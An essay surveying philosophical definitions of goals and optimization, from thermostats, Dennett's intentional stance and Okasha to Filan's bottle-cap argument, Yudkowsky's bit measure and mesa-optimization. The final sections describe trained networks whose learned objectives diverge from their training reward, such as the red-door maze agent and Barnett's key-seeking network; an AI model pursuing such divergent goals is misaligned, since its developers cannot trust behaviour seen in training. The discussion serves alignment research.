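A defender can also reply to the cream example by asking what keeps the cat at the hole, as well as what it would catch. If someone bricked up the hole or scrubbed away the smell of mice, the cat would probably leave. If someone moved the cream from one shelf of the refrigerator to another, it would stay. These responses would suggest that the goal is the mouse rather than the cream, but they would not distinguish a mouse from a vole that smelled the same. The approach resembles Powers's test for a controlled variable. It also goes beyond Braithwaite's definition,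 since it concerns what sustains the behaviour as well as where the behaviour leads.

### "Unless something prevents it"

The salmon, the shadows and the intimidating lock all get in the way of the goal. Woodfield excluded them together by asking where the behaviour would have ended without obstacles. This version of the definition depends on what counts as an obstacle, and nobody could list everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. But if an obstacle is whatever would stop the cat, the definition requires only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something stopped it.

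A definition with the clause "unless something prevented it" would give every object every goal. A cat asleep on a sofa would catch a mouse unless something prevented it, and sleep does. Likewise, a marble would climb out of its bowl unless something prevented it, and gravity does.

Requiring "ideal" or "ordinary" conditions does not obviously help. In *Teleology*, Tugby discusses another of Scheffler's examples, a dog that paws at the door of a cave in which it is trapped. If it is freezing outside, the dog may feel the cold when the door opens and decide to stay in. The conditions are less than ideal if the dog wants to leave, but they would be perfect if it wanted to feel the cold on its nose. So one has to know the goal before one can say which conditions are ideal.

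Tugby mentions in a note a more promising idea from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would display that disposition in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This handles the salmon case, because owners rarely offer salmon just as a mouse appears. It works less well for Ehring's bird, which misses nearly every time. It also implies that a very clumsy cat does not have the goal of catching mice, however many hours it spends at the hole.

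The counterfactual definition works better for the thermostat than for any of these animals. The thermostat will hold the earlier house at 20°C provided that the power stays on, nobody interferes with the sensor, and the weather stays within limits that an engineer can calculate without assuming that the thermostat has a goal. So the definition works, without being trivial, for a device whose ways of failing someone can list in advance, but this doesn't help Nagel, who wanted a general definition. Tugby argues that attempts at a general definition have failed in the same way as attempts to define dispositions, and that it is reasonable to look for something else, though he does not claim to have proved that such a definition is impossible.

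### Goals as powers

After attempts to define dispositions failed, many philosophers gave up on defining them. They hold that a disposition, or "power", is a real property that cannot be reduced to facts about what would happen. A cube of salt that never gets wet is still soluble, and on this view its solubility explains why it would dissolve in water, not the other way round.

In *Teleology*, Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a power of this kind, one whose exercise is plastic and persistent, and identifies the goal with whatever the power is directed toward. Unreached goals then need no special explanation, since things have many powers they never exercise successfully. The salmon and the shadows don't count against this view either, because what the cat or the bird would do is only evidence of its goal.

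Much of this view's appeal comes from giving up the search for a definition. Tugby draws on the philosopher N. Kroll's theory of powers, which holds that a process directed at an end would reach it if uninterrupted. Nearly the same clause made Woodfield's definition trivial. Tugby can use it without circularity because he is describing powers, not defining them, but it gives an observer no new way to find out which goal a cat has. The cat has powers to catch mice and to get cream, both plastic and persistent. Tugby distinguishes active from dormant powers, so he can say that only the power to catch mice is active at the hole. It would still be useful to know what makes that power active when there is no mouse.

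Another puzzle is how a property can be directed toward something that never happens. Tugby answers that it is directed toward a type of event, such as dissolving, and that types exist as abstract objects even if no event of that type ever occurs. This is a form of Platonism, which many philosophers reject. Goals that nobody could achieve are even harder to explain. Ehring described a man who wants to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light, which he presumably has no power to do. Tugby thinks his abstract types might include physically impossible events. He is less sure about someone trying to prove a false mathematical conjecture, and allows that this case might need a separate account.

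For simple devices, the theory adds little that an engineer could use. An engineer who knows the wiring, the dial and the weather can predict nothing more by positing an irreducible power to hold the room at 20°C. Tugby could reply that the theory was never meant to add predictions, and that the wiring behaves as it does only because metals have powers of their own. But the theory leaves the equilibrium problem unsolved. On Kroll's view even an electron's charge is directed toward an end, so Tugby needs plasticity and persistence to distinguish goals from other ends, and the marble in the bowl has some of both. Tugby is inclined to accept a low threshold for goal-directedness and sees no strong reason against calling the marble slightly goal-directed.

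### Goals as inner representations

Frederick Adams in 1979 and R. J. Faber in 1986 defended the rival proposal that a system with a goal contains a representation of that goal. According to Adams, the system gets its feedback through this representation, so the target need not send any signals. The representation would solve both of Scheffler's difficulties. A cat can represent a mouse that does not exist, and if it represents a mouse, its goal is a mouse rather than cream.

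Adams applied this to the thermostat and thought the position of the dial might represent its target. That gives the right answer for the house at −25°C, where the behaviour is the same at every setting even though the dial's position differs. It would also rule out the marble as goal-directed, because no part of the marble represents the bottom of the bowl.

Tugby objects in *Teleology* that a thermostat does not literally represent anything to itself, because it has nothing like a mind. A person can read the dial, but a goal that depended on a reader would not belong to the thermostat. He adds that representing something that may not exist requires intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He doubts that anyone can explain intentionality without mentioning goals or purposes.

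Suppose the factory mislabelled a thermostat's dial, printing "25" at the setting that keeps the room at 20°C. If the dial represents what is printed on it, the thermostat's goal is 25°C, and it never reaches that goal even though it holds the room steady. If the dial represents 20°C, that must be because the thermostat would switch the furnace off at 20°C, so the representation adds nothing to the counterfactual definition. The cat may be different, since a scientist might one day identify what its brain represents from evidence other than what it would chase.

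Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead base goals on how an organism maintains itself. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor in the organism's sensing and moving, which could be present while the cat crouches, whether or not there is a mouse. The drawback is that a thermostat would have no goals of its own, because it does nothing to keep itself going.

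## The thermostat as a holder of beliefs and desires

Taylor's account of purpose required beliefs and desires, which most people would say a thermostat lacks. In the 1970s John McCarthy argued that a thermostat does have beliefs, though very few. He was interested in programs that would have to reason about what people and other machines know, so he wanted to establish when it is correct to say that something has beliefs.

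McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief to machines. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. It can therefore be legitimate even if nobody needs it.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and leaves it unchanged in between. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and none about its own beliefs. He added that it need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase is part of our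 language, not the thermostat's.

These beliefs do not fully predict whether the furnace is on. If the setting is 20°C and the room is at 20°C, the thermostat believes that the room is OK, but the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too hot. This would not have troubled McCarthy, who thought that descriptions of people in terms of their beliefs are always incomplete too.

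He set conditions to stop people from ascribing beliefs arbitrarily. The beliefs should be consistent, they should come from observation or follow from other beliefs, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. This excludes stones, which do nothing that a belief would help to explain. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to say what a car would believe, so complexity is not the test.

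McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs even to a computer program whose complete text is available:

1. Its state at a given moment may be hard to observe, and beliefs may be the easiest way to express what someone can find out about it.
2. Simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow.
3. Beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish.
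4. They may be easier to understand than the program's text.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults.
6. They may be the best way to describe how one program differs from another.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defended doing so partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. But he thought that such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. Ascribing beliefs also has a small practical benefit, because the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

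Describing thermostats as having beliefs can also help with repairs. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was the case; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. McCarthy also imagined a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. He wanted to say that it still knows the room is too cold, because this description helps a repairer see that the fault lies beyond the thermostat.

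### Searle's objection and McCarthy's answer

The philosopher John Searle attacked the idea that thermostats have beliefs in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). The paper is famous for its Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

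Searle argued that because tools extend our own purposes, we naturally describe them in terms that literally apply only to us. We say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an automatic door knows when to open. He thought that nothing follows from such metaphors. McCarthy, however, seemed to mean his claim literally, and Searle took this as a reason to reject the theory behind it. The study of the mind, Searle wrote, starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a theory is false if it denies this.

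Searle said he was asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs, but he did offer two considerations in support. The first was that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. The second was that if thermostats have beliefs, then minds are everywhere, and a science of the mind built on that view could not explain how a mind differs from a thermostat or a liver.

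McCarthy replied briefly in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that Searle had misunderstood him and that he did not think telephones and light switches have beliefs. In his view, a system has beliefs only if ascribing beliefs that meet the conditions is the best way to express what someone knows about it. His example was telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child can use this explanation without knowing anything about switches. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but a theory of numbers that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

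McCarthy replies to the charge that minds are everywhere. His conditions exclude stones, and thermostats still differ from people in many ways, such as lacking reasoning and beliefs about beliefs. In a draft of a popular article, McCarthy (1983) proposed considering mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine has a mind. On this approach, a thermostat could have a belief even though it cannot be nervous about it. Many animals would also fail parts of Searle's list, since it is hard to imagine a frog, for example, holding a belief dogmatically.

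The candle example creates a new difficulty, though. Ascribing beliefs may be the best way for a child to express what she knows about the thermostat, but an engineer would do better to describe the switch. If having beliefs depends on which description is best for the person giving it, the same thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett introduced a similar view in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and defended it against this kind of objection in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one works out what the thing ought to believe and want, given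 its situation and purpose, and predicts it will act accordingly. For example, one predicts that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the desired temperature.

Dennett held that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this method yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He saw that the method works at least a little on some odd things. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett also tried the method on a lectern. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. He excluded the lectern because everyone already knew that it would do nothing, so ascribing the belief and the desire yielded no new predictions.

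He called the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, about the room and the boiler, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. So Dennett replaced the words with letters. The device can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. Someone could attach the same control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and the letters would then stand for different things:

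| Attached to | A | F | G | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A house | The room | Warm | Cold | Turn on the boiler |
| A tank | The tank | Full | Empty | Open the inlet |
| A train | The train | Fast | Slow | Open the throttle |

Nothing in the thermostat's mechanism gives a reason to prefer the first row. If the thermostat's state is about a particular boiler, that is only because someone connected it to that boiler.

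Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. He gave it an eye to recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they could tell it how cold they were, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it was probably somewhere cold if it learned that it was in Winnipeg in December. He also gave it more ways to act, such as choosing the boiler's fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping around the doors and windows.

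Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. The original mechanism could also control a train, but not once it looks for shivering people and orders heating fuel. If someone moved the improved thermostat to a different environment, it would detect the move and its internal state would change. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He finds no point in the process at which real representation suddenly begins. A thermostat and a person differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works.

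McCarthy made a similar argument using an analogy from codebreaking, which Dennett cites. A very short coded message may have several sensible solutions, but a longer one almost never does. In notes on Searle, McCarthy (1986) wrote that a simple substitution cipher has a unique solution once the message reaches around 20 letters. In a letter to Dennett later that year, McCarthy (1986) wrote that most systems likewise have only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, and that objects produced by neither design nor natural selection almost always have none worth considering. A plain thermostat, with its three states, is like a very short message, and Dennett's additions to the thermostat are like making the message longer.

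The thought experiment explains well how a state can come to be about one thing and not another. It may not explain how a device comes to have beliefs at all. Searle had already considered a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, and thought these added no understanding. He imagined himself inside the robot, matching symbols by rule without knowing that some came from the camera and others moved the limbs. He could say the same of a thermostat with an eye and an ear.

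But the man in the robot is only one part of it. McCarthy accepted that the man in the Chinese room understands no Chinese, but answered that the process he carries out might, if it met certain further conditions. Searle replied to this kind of answer by having the man memorise all the rules, so that the whole system is inside him. He argued that if the man does not understand, no part of him can. This inference is weak because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Searle's example therefore does not show that the improved thermostat has no beliefs, although this objection does not establish that the process understands anything.

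### Whether the goal depends on the observer

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. If believers are whatever the stance helps to predict, we would seem not to be believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

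Dennett replied that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martian doesn't know this, it has missed a real pattern, even though its predictions were correct.

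With this reply, Dennett also avoids the three objections Bedau raised against making goals depend on people's interest. The intentional stance would have worked on a trilobite, although nobody was there to try it, and it would work on creatures that nobody has discovered. Dennett can also agree that caring about a marble does not give it a goal, because caring does not make the marble's behaviour easier to predict.

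The marble is still a problem for Dennett's account, because the intentional stance predicts its motion correctly if we say that it wants to be at the bottom of the bowl and believes that the way there is downhill. Dennett could exclude it as he excluded the lectern, by saying that we learn nothing new by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But what counts as new depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer who knows how a thermostat works learns nothing new by attributing beliefs to it, so by this test it has no beliefs for the engineer. For the same reason, people have no beliefs for a Martian who can predict their behavior from physics.

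Relying on real patterns avoids this problem but does not exclude the marble. Thermostats with metal strips share a pattern with thermostats that use electronic sensors, and steel balls in glass bowls share another with oranges in wooden bowls. An engineer can describe the first pattern as negative feedback, and a physicist can describe the second as movement toward the lowest potential energy. Both patterns exist regardless of who observes them, but neither description refers to beliefs. Dennett therefore has to show that people follow a pattern that can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires, and his stockbroker example supports this better than any thermostat example could.

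In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) argued that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is justified only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover all the cases, so there is no need to mention what the animal wants. There would be a reason to mention it if many kinds of stimulus led to many kinds of movement, and all they had in common was that the animal could get food by moving in that way.

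Bennett thought that the plain thermostat fails this condition, and he seems to be right, since it responds to one quantity by working one switch. The improved thermostat passes because it responds to a shivering person, a spoken complaint and the date in Winnipeg, which have little in common except that they are signs of cold. Its responses, such as ordering fuel and checking the weather stripping, also have little in common except that they help to keep the room warm. Dennett can therefore hold that the differences are of degree and still deny that the plain thermostat has beliefs, because, as Bennett says, things can fall off the bottom of a scale. Bennett also advised Dennett to stop talking about a "stance", because the word suggests that beliefs are more a matter of choice than Dennett thinks.

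A faulty thermostat raises a separate problem because, as Bedau noted, a malfunctioning system will have the wrong goal if behaviour alone determines its goals. A thermostat with crossed wires keeps heating a room that is already too hot, so we predict it best by saying that it wants the room hot. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the desires that a thing ought to have given its purpose. Here that would be a desire for 20°C, which predicts the opposite of what the thermostat does. He accepts that the intentional stance can fail for a damaged thing, and that there may then be no fact about exactly what it believes or wants. This is reasonable for a half-melted thermostat, but less convincing for one that still works predictably with two wires swapped.

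### Okasha on projected goals

Dennett's view leaves open whether the goals biologists attribute to living things are real or whether people project them onto nature. Okasha considers both possibilities and reaches different conclusions for different uses of the word "goal".

He is most sceptical about the broad use that Nagel and Mayr had in mind. He suggests that a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's growth into a frog and the immune system's production of T cells may have nothing in common except our reaction to them, because each looks as if someone were aiming at a result. He thinks attempts to find a common pattern in their behaviour have failed. He sees the best hope of showing that the class is real in finding that each process contains an inner state that represents its end and helps to bring it about. He does not require the representation to be conscious, but he doubts that genes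 represent an adult frog in the necessary way.

Okasha thinks that desires and beliefs, or states much like them, probably do cause some animal behaviour, since they cause ours and we share ancestors and much of our neurophysiology with other animals. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing to lead predators away from their young, and they adjust the performance to the predator's position and movements. Scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching.

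The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for such behaviour. An animal should stop acting for a reward it no longer wants, and it should be able to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward. A thermostat passes something like the first test, because it stops heating if someone turns down the dial. It fails the second, because it cannot learn that its wires are crossed. The device described earlier, which swaps the wires when the room gets too hot or too cold, comes closer to passing. Okasha considers the second test too strict, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what.

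Biologists often explain how a behaviour evolved by saying that an animal wants something. They may say, for example, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks that the bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true, but that the metaphor captures a real pattern. A bee's traits have mostly evolved to serve one overall goal, which a list of each trait's function would not show. This pattern fails in some male fruit flies, which carry genes on the X chromosome that kill sperm bearing a Y chromosome. These genes help the X chromosome spread at the fly's expense, so a biologist who treated such a fly as an agent with a single goal would misunderstand it.

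Dennett and Okasha agree that talk of wants can track something objective. But Dennett thinks fitting the pattern well enough is all there is to having beliefs and desires, while Okasha thinks the bee fits a pattern and still doesn't want anything. Okasha allows that Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real wanting from behaving as if one wanted something, but he points out that a blurred line can still have clear cases on both sides. He adds that if there is a sharp line, experiments on behaviour could not find it, because apparent wanting would by definition produce the same behaviour as real wanting.

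## The bottle cap and the liver as counterexamples to outcome-based definitions

The intentional stance is least useful to someone who can already compute what a thing will do. Daniel Filan had such a person in mind when he published his post about bottle caps in August 2018. He worried that people might write programs that contain optimizers without realising it. In deep reinforcement learning, for example, a training process adjusts a controller, a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions, until its actions earn a high reward. But the controller might do some optimizing of its own, choosing actions that score well on a measure that has so far tracked the reward but may not continue to.

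*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door it meets in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may still go to the door, or it may go just as skilfully to whatever is red. Its behaviour in training is consistent with either possibility.

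Filan wanted a definition that would let someone recognise an optimizing controller from its code alone, so he rejected definitions that rely on the intentional stance.

### Yudkowsky's bits and Oesterheld's odds

The post mainly criticized the counterfactual definition of optimization, which holds that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Filan attributed definitions of this type to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and to Caspar Oesterheld.

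Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits. One ranks the possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the outcome that occurred, and divides by the total number of outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the score in bits:

bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits.

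Suppose there are 1,024 ways to arrange the plastic of a bottle cap on top of a bottle, and only one of them keeps the water in. The cap then scores −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. If four arrangements would work, it scores 8 bits. The score also depends on what we compare the cap with. An open bottle on a quiet shelf might still hold its water the next day half the time, and compared with that, the cap scores only 1 bit.

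Ten bits of optimization are also weaker evidence of an optimizer than they seem. A reader of Yudkowsky's posts pointed out that if every optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was no optimizer, even though it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without one.

Yudkowsky applied the measure to products differently than Filan's summary suggests. Almost no arrangement of the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a Toyota Corolla is a car, so its designer had to hit a tiny target. That is why Yudkowsky called the Corolla optimized. By the same reasoning, the 10 bits measure what the bottle cap's designer achieved. But the formula does not assign the bits to the designer rather than the cap, so anyone using it to find optimizers needs another way to decide between them.

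Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, was working on a problem in ethics. He imagined a world made only of cells that change by fixed rules, and asked which structures in it have preferences that morality should take into account. One could put a structure in various environments and see which quantities it increases. Some increases would reveal nothing, he noted. Entropy, for example, goes up whether or not the structure is there. He expressed the idea with Bayes' theorem, where *s* is the structure and *u* is a possible goal:

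P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) ÷ P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted *u* would have chosen that structure. P(u) is how plausible the goal is to begin with, and Oesterheld suggested making it higher for simpler goals.

Someone who wanted to keep the water in would choose the cap's arrangement from the 1,024, while someone who didn't care would choose it one time in 1,024. Finding the cap therefore multiplies by 1,024 the odds that the chooser wanted to keep the water in. That factor is 2¹⁰, which is Yudkowsky's 10 bits again. If the odds were 1 to 99 before, they are now about 10 to 1.

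To get this result, Oesterheld deliberately treated "*u* is the structure's goal" as equivalent to "whoever chose the structure had *u* as a goal." Whoever chose a bottle cap's structure did have *u* as a goal, but Filan argues that the cap itself does not.

### The cap as a rigid object

If a bottle has no lid, or a loose one, its water will probably evaporate or spill. The water is much more likely to stay in with the lid screwed on, so the counterfactual definition implies that the lid is optimizing for that outcome. Filan, who credited the example to the alignment researcher Abram Demski, answered that the lid is just a rigid object and the optimizer was whoever designed it.

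Calling a bottle cap an optimizer would do little harm, but the same reasoning applies to controllers. Training keeps a controller because it earns more reward than a random one would. By the counterfactual definition, every well-trained controller therefore optimizes for reward, even one that merely follows fixed rules, so the definition cannot distinguish the controllers that Filan was worried about from the others.

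Filan did not find the cap a very compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky had a way to exclude it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky added that one should describe something as optimizing only if there is no better description. If a coin always comes up heads, one can say so without adding that it wants to. Similarly, it is simpler to describe a cap as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something that optimizes.

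This move made Filan uneasy. He thought a system should still count as an optimizer if it fell short of the best possible performance in complicated ways that were easy to predict from its source code. For example, a bug might make a chess program undervalue its knights. We couldn't predict the resulting blunders just from knowing that the program tries to win, but we could predict all of them from its code. On Yudkowsky's condition, the code might then be the better description, and the program would not be an optimizer even though it compares thousands of moves before each turn.

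Yudkowsky acknowledged that his condition is more about what an observer knows than about the system. His example was a mind powerful enough to predict people without the intentional stance, like Nozick's Martians. Anyone who checks a program's source code is in much the same position, so the condition is of little use for Filan's purpose.

### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's other example was his own liver, which is too complex to describe simply as a rigid object. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die, earn nothing and have much less money in the bank. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. So his liver counts as optimizing his bank balance under the counterfactual definition.

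Filan thought it was more accurate to say that the liver removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion. He added that this is a less precise account of what the liver does, which puzzled one reader. He may have meant that a list of jobs doesn't specify how much of each protein the liver makes, whereas "whatever keeps Filan earning" would narrow the range of possible amounts. He could still explain the liver's connection with money without calling it an optimizer of his income. Evolution produced the liver while roughly optimizing for animals that reproduce, and the liver helps with digestion, which a person needs to earn money.

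The liver is a different kind of counterexample from the bottle cap, which does not seem to pursue anything. The liver regulates blood sugar, storing it when there is too much and releasing it when there is too little. A defender of the definition could accept that the liver optimizes something, but the definition would still have picked the wrong goal, much as Braithwaite's definition allowed both the mouse and the cream as goals in Scheffler's example.

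Oesterheld's proposal does better here than Filan's summary of it, because it compares different environments. If a retired man spends £500 a month more than his pension, each extra year that his liver keeps him alive reduces his bank balance by £6,000. Livers raise the balances of people who are saving and lower those of people who are using up their savings, but they keep both groups alive. This suggests that health is a better candidate for the liver's goal than money. However, comparing environments would not exclude every absurd goal, because some quantities, such as the total number of breaths a person takes, go up whenever the person lives longer.

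### Replies to the two examples

One reader observed that powerful optimizers had produced both the cap and the liver, and suggested using the definition to identify things produced by optimizers rather than optimizers themselves. Under this rule, if a quantity is much higher than it would be without some system, the system is *downstream* of something that optimizes the quantity. Filan agreed that this origin was important but thought the new rule still gave wrong answers. There would be no Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, yet the crust is not the product of anything that was optimizing the number of Holiday Inns. Similarly, his liver is not the product of something that was optimizing his income.

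The answer was to require that the optimizer also be among the system's causes. That excludes the crust, because it existed long before anyone built a hotel. But the amended rule cannot define an optimizer, because applying it requires already knowing what an optimizer is. It also doesn't help with controllers, since we already know that a training process produced them.

Another suggestion, from a reader, was to look at the steps between the liver and the bank balance. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so it is better to call it an optimizer of health. But it affects health only by changing the blood, and the same reasoning leads back to the liver's exact physical effects. The reader saw this and proposed a penalty for complicated goals. Most people would then stop at health, while a medical scientist, who finds the liver's chemistry fairly simple, would stop at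 a list of chemical jobs, so the liver's goal would depend on who was describing it. Filan was more hopeful about the related idea of a subgoal. He thought it was an idea about computation, so studying it might lead to the kind of definition he wanted.

Someone else imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Nobody could remove it, whereas a child can unscrew an ordinary cap. On this view, a genuine optimizer succeeds in far more circumstances, including when somebody is working against it. This is close to the idea of persistence, and Alex Flint later based his definition of an optimizing system on something similar.

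Another reader asked how to count and weight the circumstances, since boulders outperform people at some tasks under realistic conditions. Suppose 99 of every 100 threats to the water in an ordinary kitchen are knocks, tilts and warm air, and the other is a person who unscrews the lid. The plain cap keeps the water in against 99 per cent of the threats, and the superintelligent cap against 100 per cent. The difference is large only if we give determined opponents much more weight than their 1 per cent share of the threats. There may be good reasons to do that, but the definition doesn't provide them.

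A further proposal required an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect sensing to action in a way that tends to raise some quantity. A bottle cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. A liver senses the blood, but the state of the blood is very weak evidence about a bank balance. This proposal handles both of Filan's examples better than the other replies do, and it resembles the idea that a heater differs from a marble in having a separate sensor. But it would not solve Filan's original problem, because all his controllers would qualify. They take in observations and choose among actions, and training has made those actions tend to raise the reward.

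The reader who brought up the bubbles in boiling water gave the most sweeping reply, which was that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who treat things as human. The algorithm Filan offered as a counterexample was UCB, a standard method for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. It favours options that have had high payoffs or that it has seldom tried.

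### Optimization as internal search

Filan thought that a good definition of optimization should refer to the algorithm a system runs, though his post did not offer one. He recognised gradient ascent as optimization, for example, because each step improves the objective a little. Hubinger and colleagues cited the post and used the bottle cap to introduce such a definition. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. An objective function is a rule that gives each option a score.

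The designer of a bottle cap considered possible tools for keeping water in a bottle, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what some process has optimized a thing to do and "goal" for what the thing itself optimizes for, so a cap has a purpose but no goal. They grant that one could describe even a cap or a brick as maximizing a function that equals 1 if the object does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. But this description is not useful, because it only restates that the object behaves as it does.

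"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that the paper takes as the opposite of "meta". When Hubinger appeared on the AXRP podcast, its host, Filan, questioned the emphasis on what happens inside the network. Training selects networks mostly by their behaviour, and researchers know little about how they work inside, so he suggested that behaviour might be easier to reason about. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective from one that has learned rules of thumb with the same results. The two differ only in their internal workings until the situation changes, when they may behave very differently.

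Besides bottle caps, Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes plants, which they think merely carry out routines that evolution has selected, and most networks that classify images. Demski, who had come up with the bottle cap example, thought the definition excluded too much. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguished processes that can try many options and keep the best from processes that get only one attempt. A program that tests thousands of settings for a neural network is doing selection, while a heat-seeking missile is doing control because it flies a single path and has to correct its course on the way.

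Thermostats and plants are also controllers in Demski's sense. A guided missile might contain a simple model of where its target is going, but if it steers by a formula and never compares plans, it has no goal by the 2019 definition. The same would be true of the torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues called intrinsically purposeful. A chess program both controls and searches, since it has to play each game well and searches through possible moves to do so. Demski thought that things start to resemble agents somewhere before that point. He suggested that someone might invent a measure of control that gave bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one, even though neither searches.

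Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that the definition also excludes people, although Hubinger and colleagues had used them as an example of optimizers that evolution produced. He thought people usually consider three or four options at most, after habits and rules of thumb have settled most of the decision, and have no explicit objective function for comparing them. One reader replied with a story about two prisoners. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape, while Bob spends an hour a day planning one. If five layers of security each work 90 per cent of the time, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding them all open. Bob can look for a way to make them all fail at once, so even a small amount of search can matter a lot.

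Barnett's other example is more damaging. He described a network that learns to head for the nearest key in a maze because keys have usually led to reward. It could do this by following the wall until it saw a key and then moving toward it. If the reward later depended on something else, the network would go on collecting keys competently. This is very close to the failure that worried Filan, and it involves no search. One of the 2019 paper's authors agreed that "mesa-optimization" was too specific and that the important claim was that a system's own goals can differ from the reward used to train it. The paper had already said in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

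The requirement that the objective be explicit causes trouble as well. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* points out that nothing in nature contains an explicit measure of fitness, so evolution itself seems to fail the definition. A reader of that post offered a single line of code that also fails it. The line repeatedly replaces a number y with:

y × (1.5 − xy²/2)

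Running the line repeatedly brings y closer to 1/√x. If x is 4, the answer should be 0.5, and starting from 0.3, the line gives 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and then 0.49998. The line in effect minimizes the difference between x and 1/y², but it never calculates that difference.

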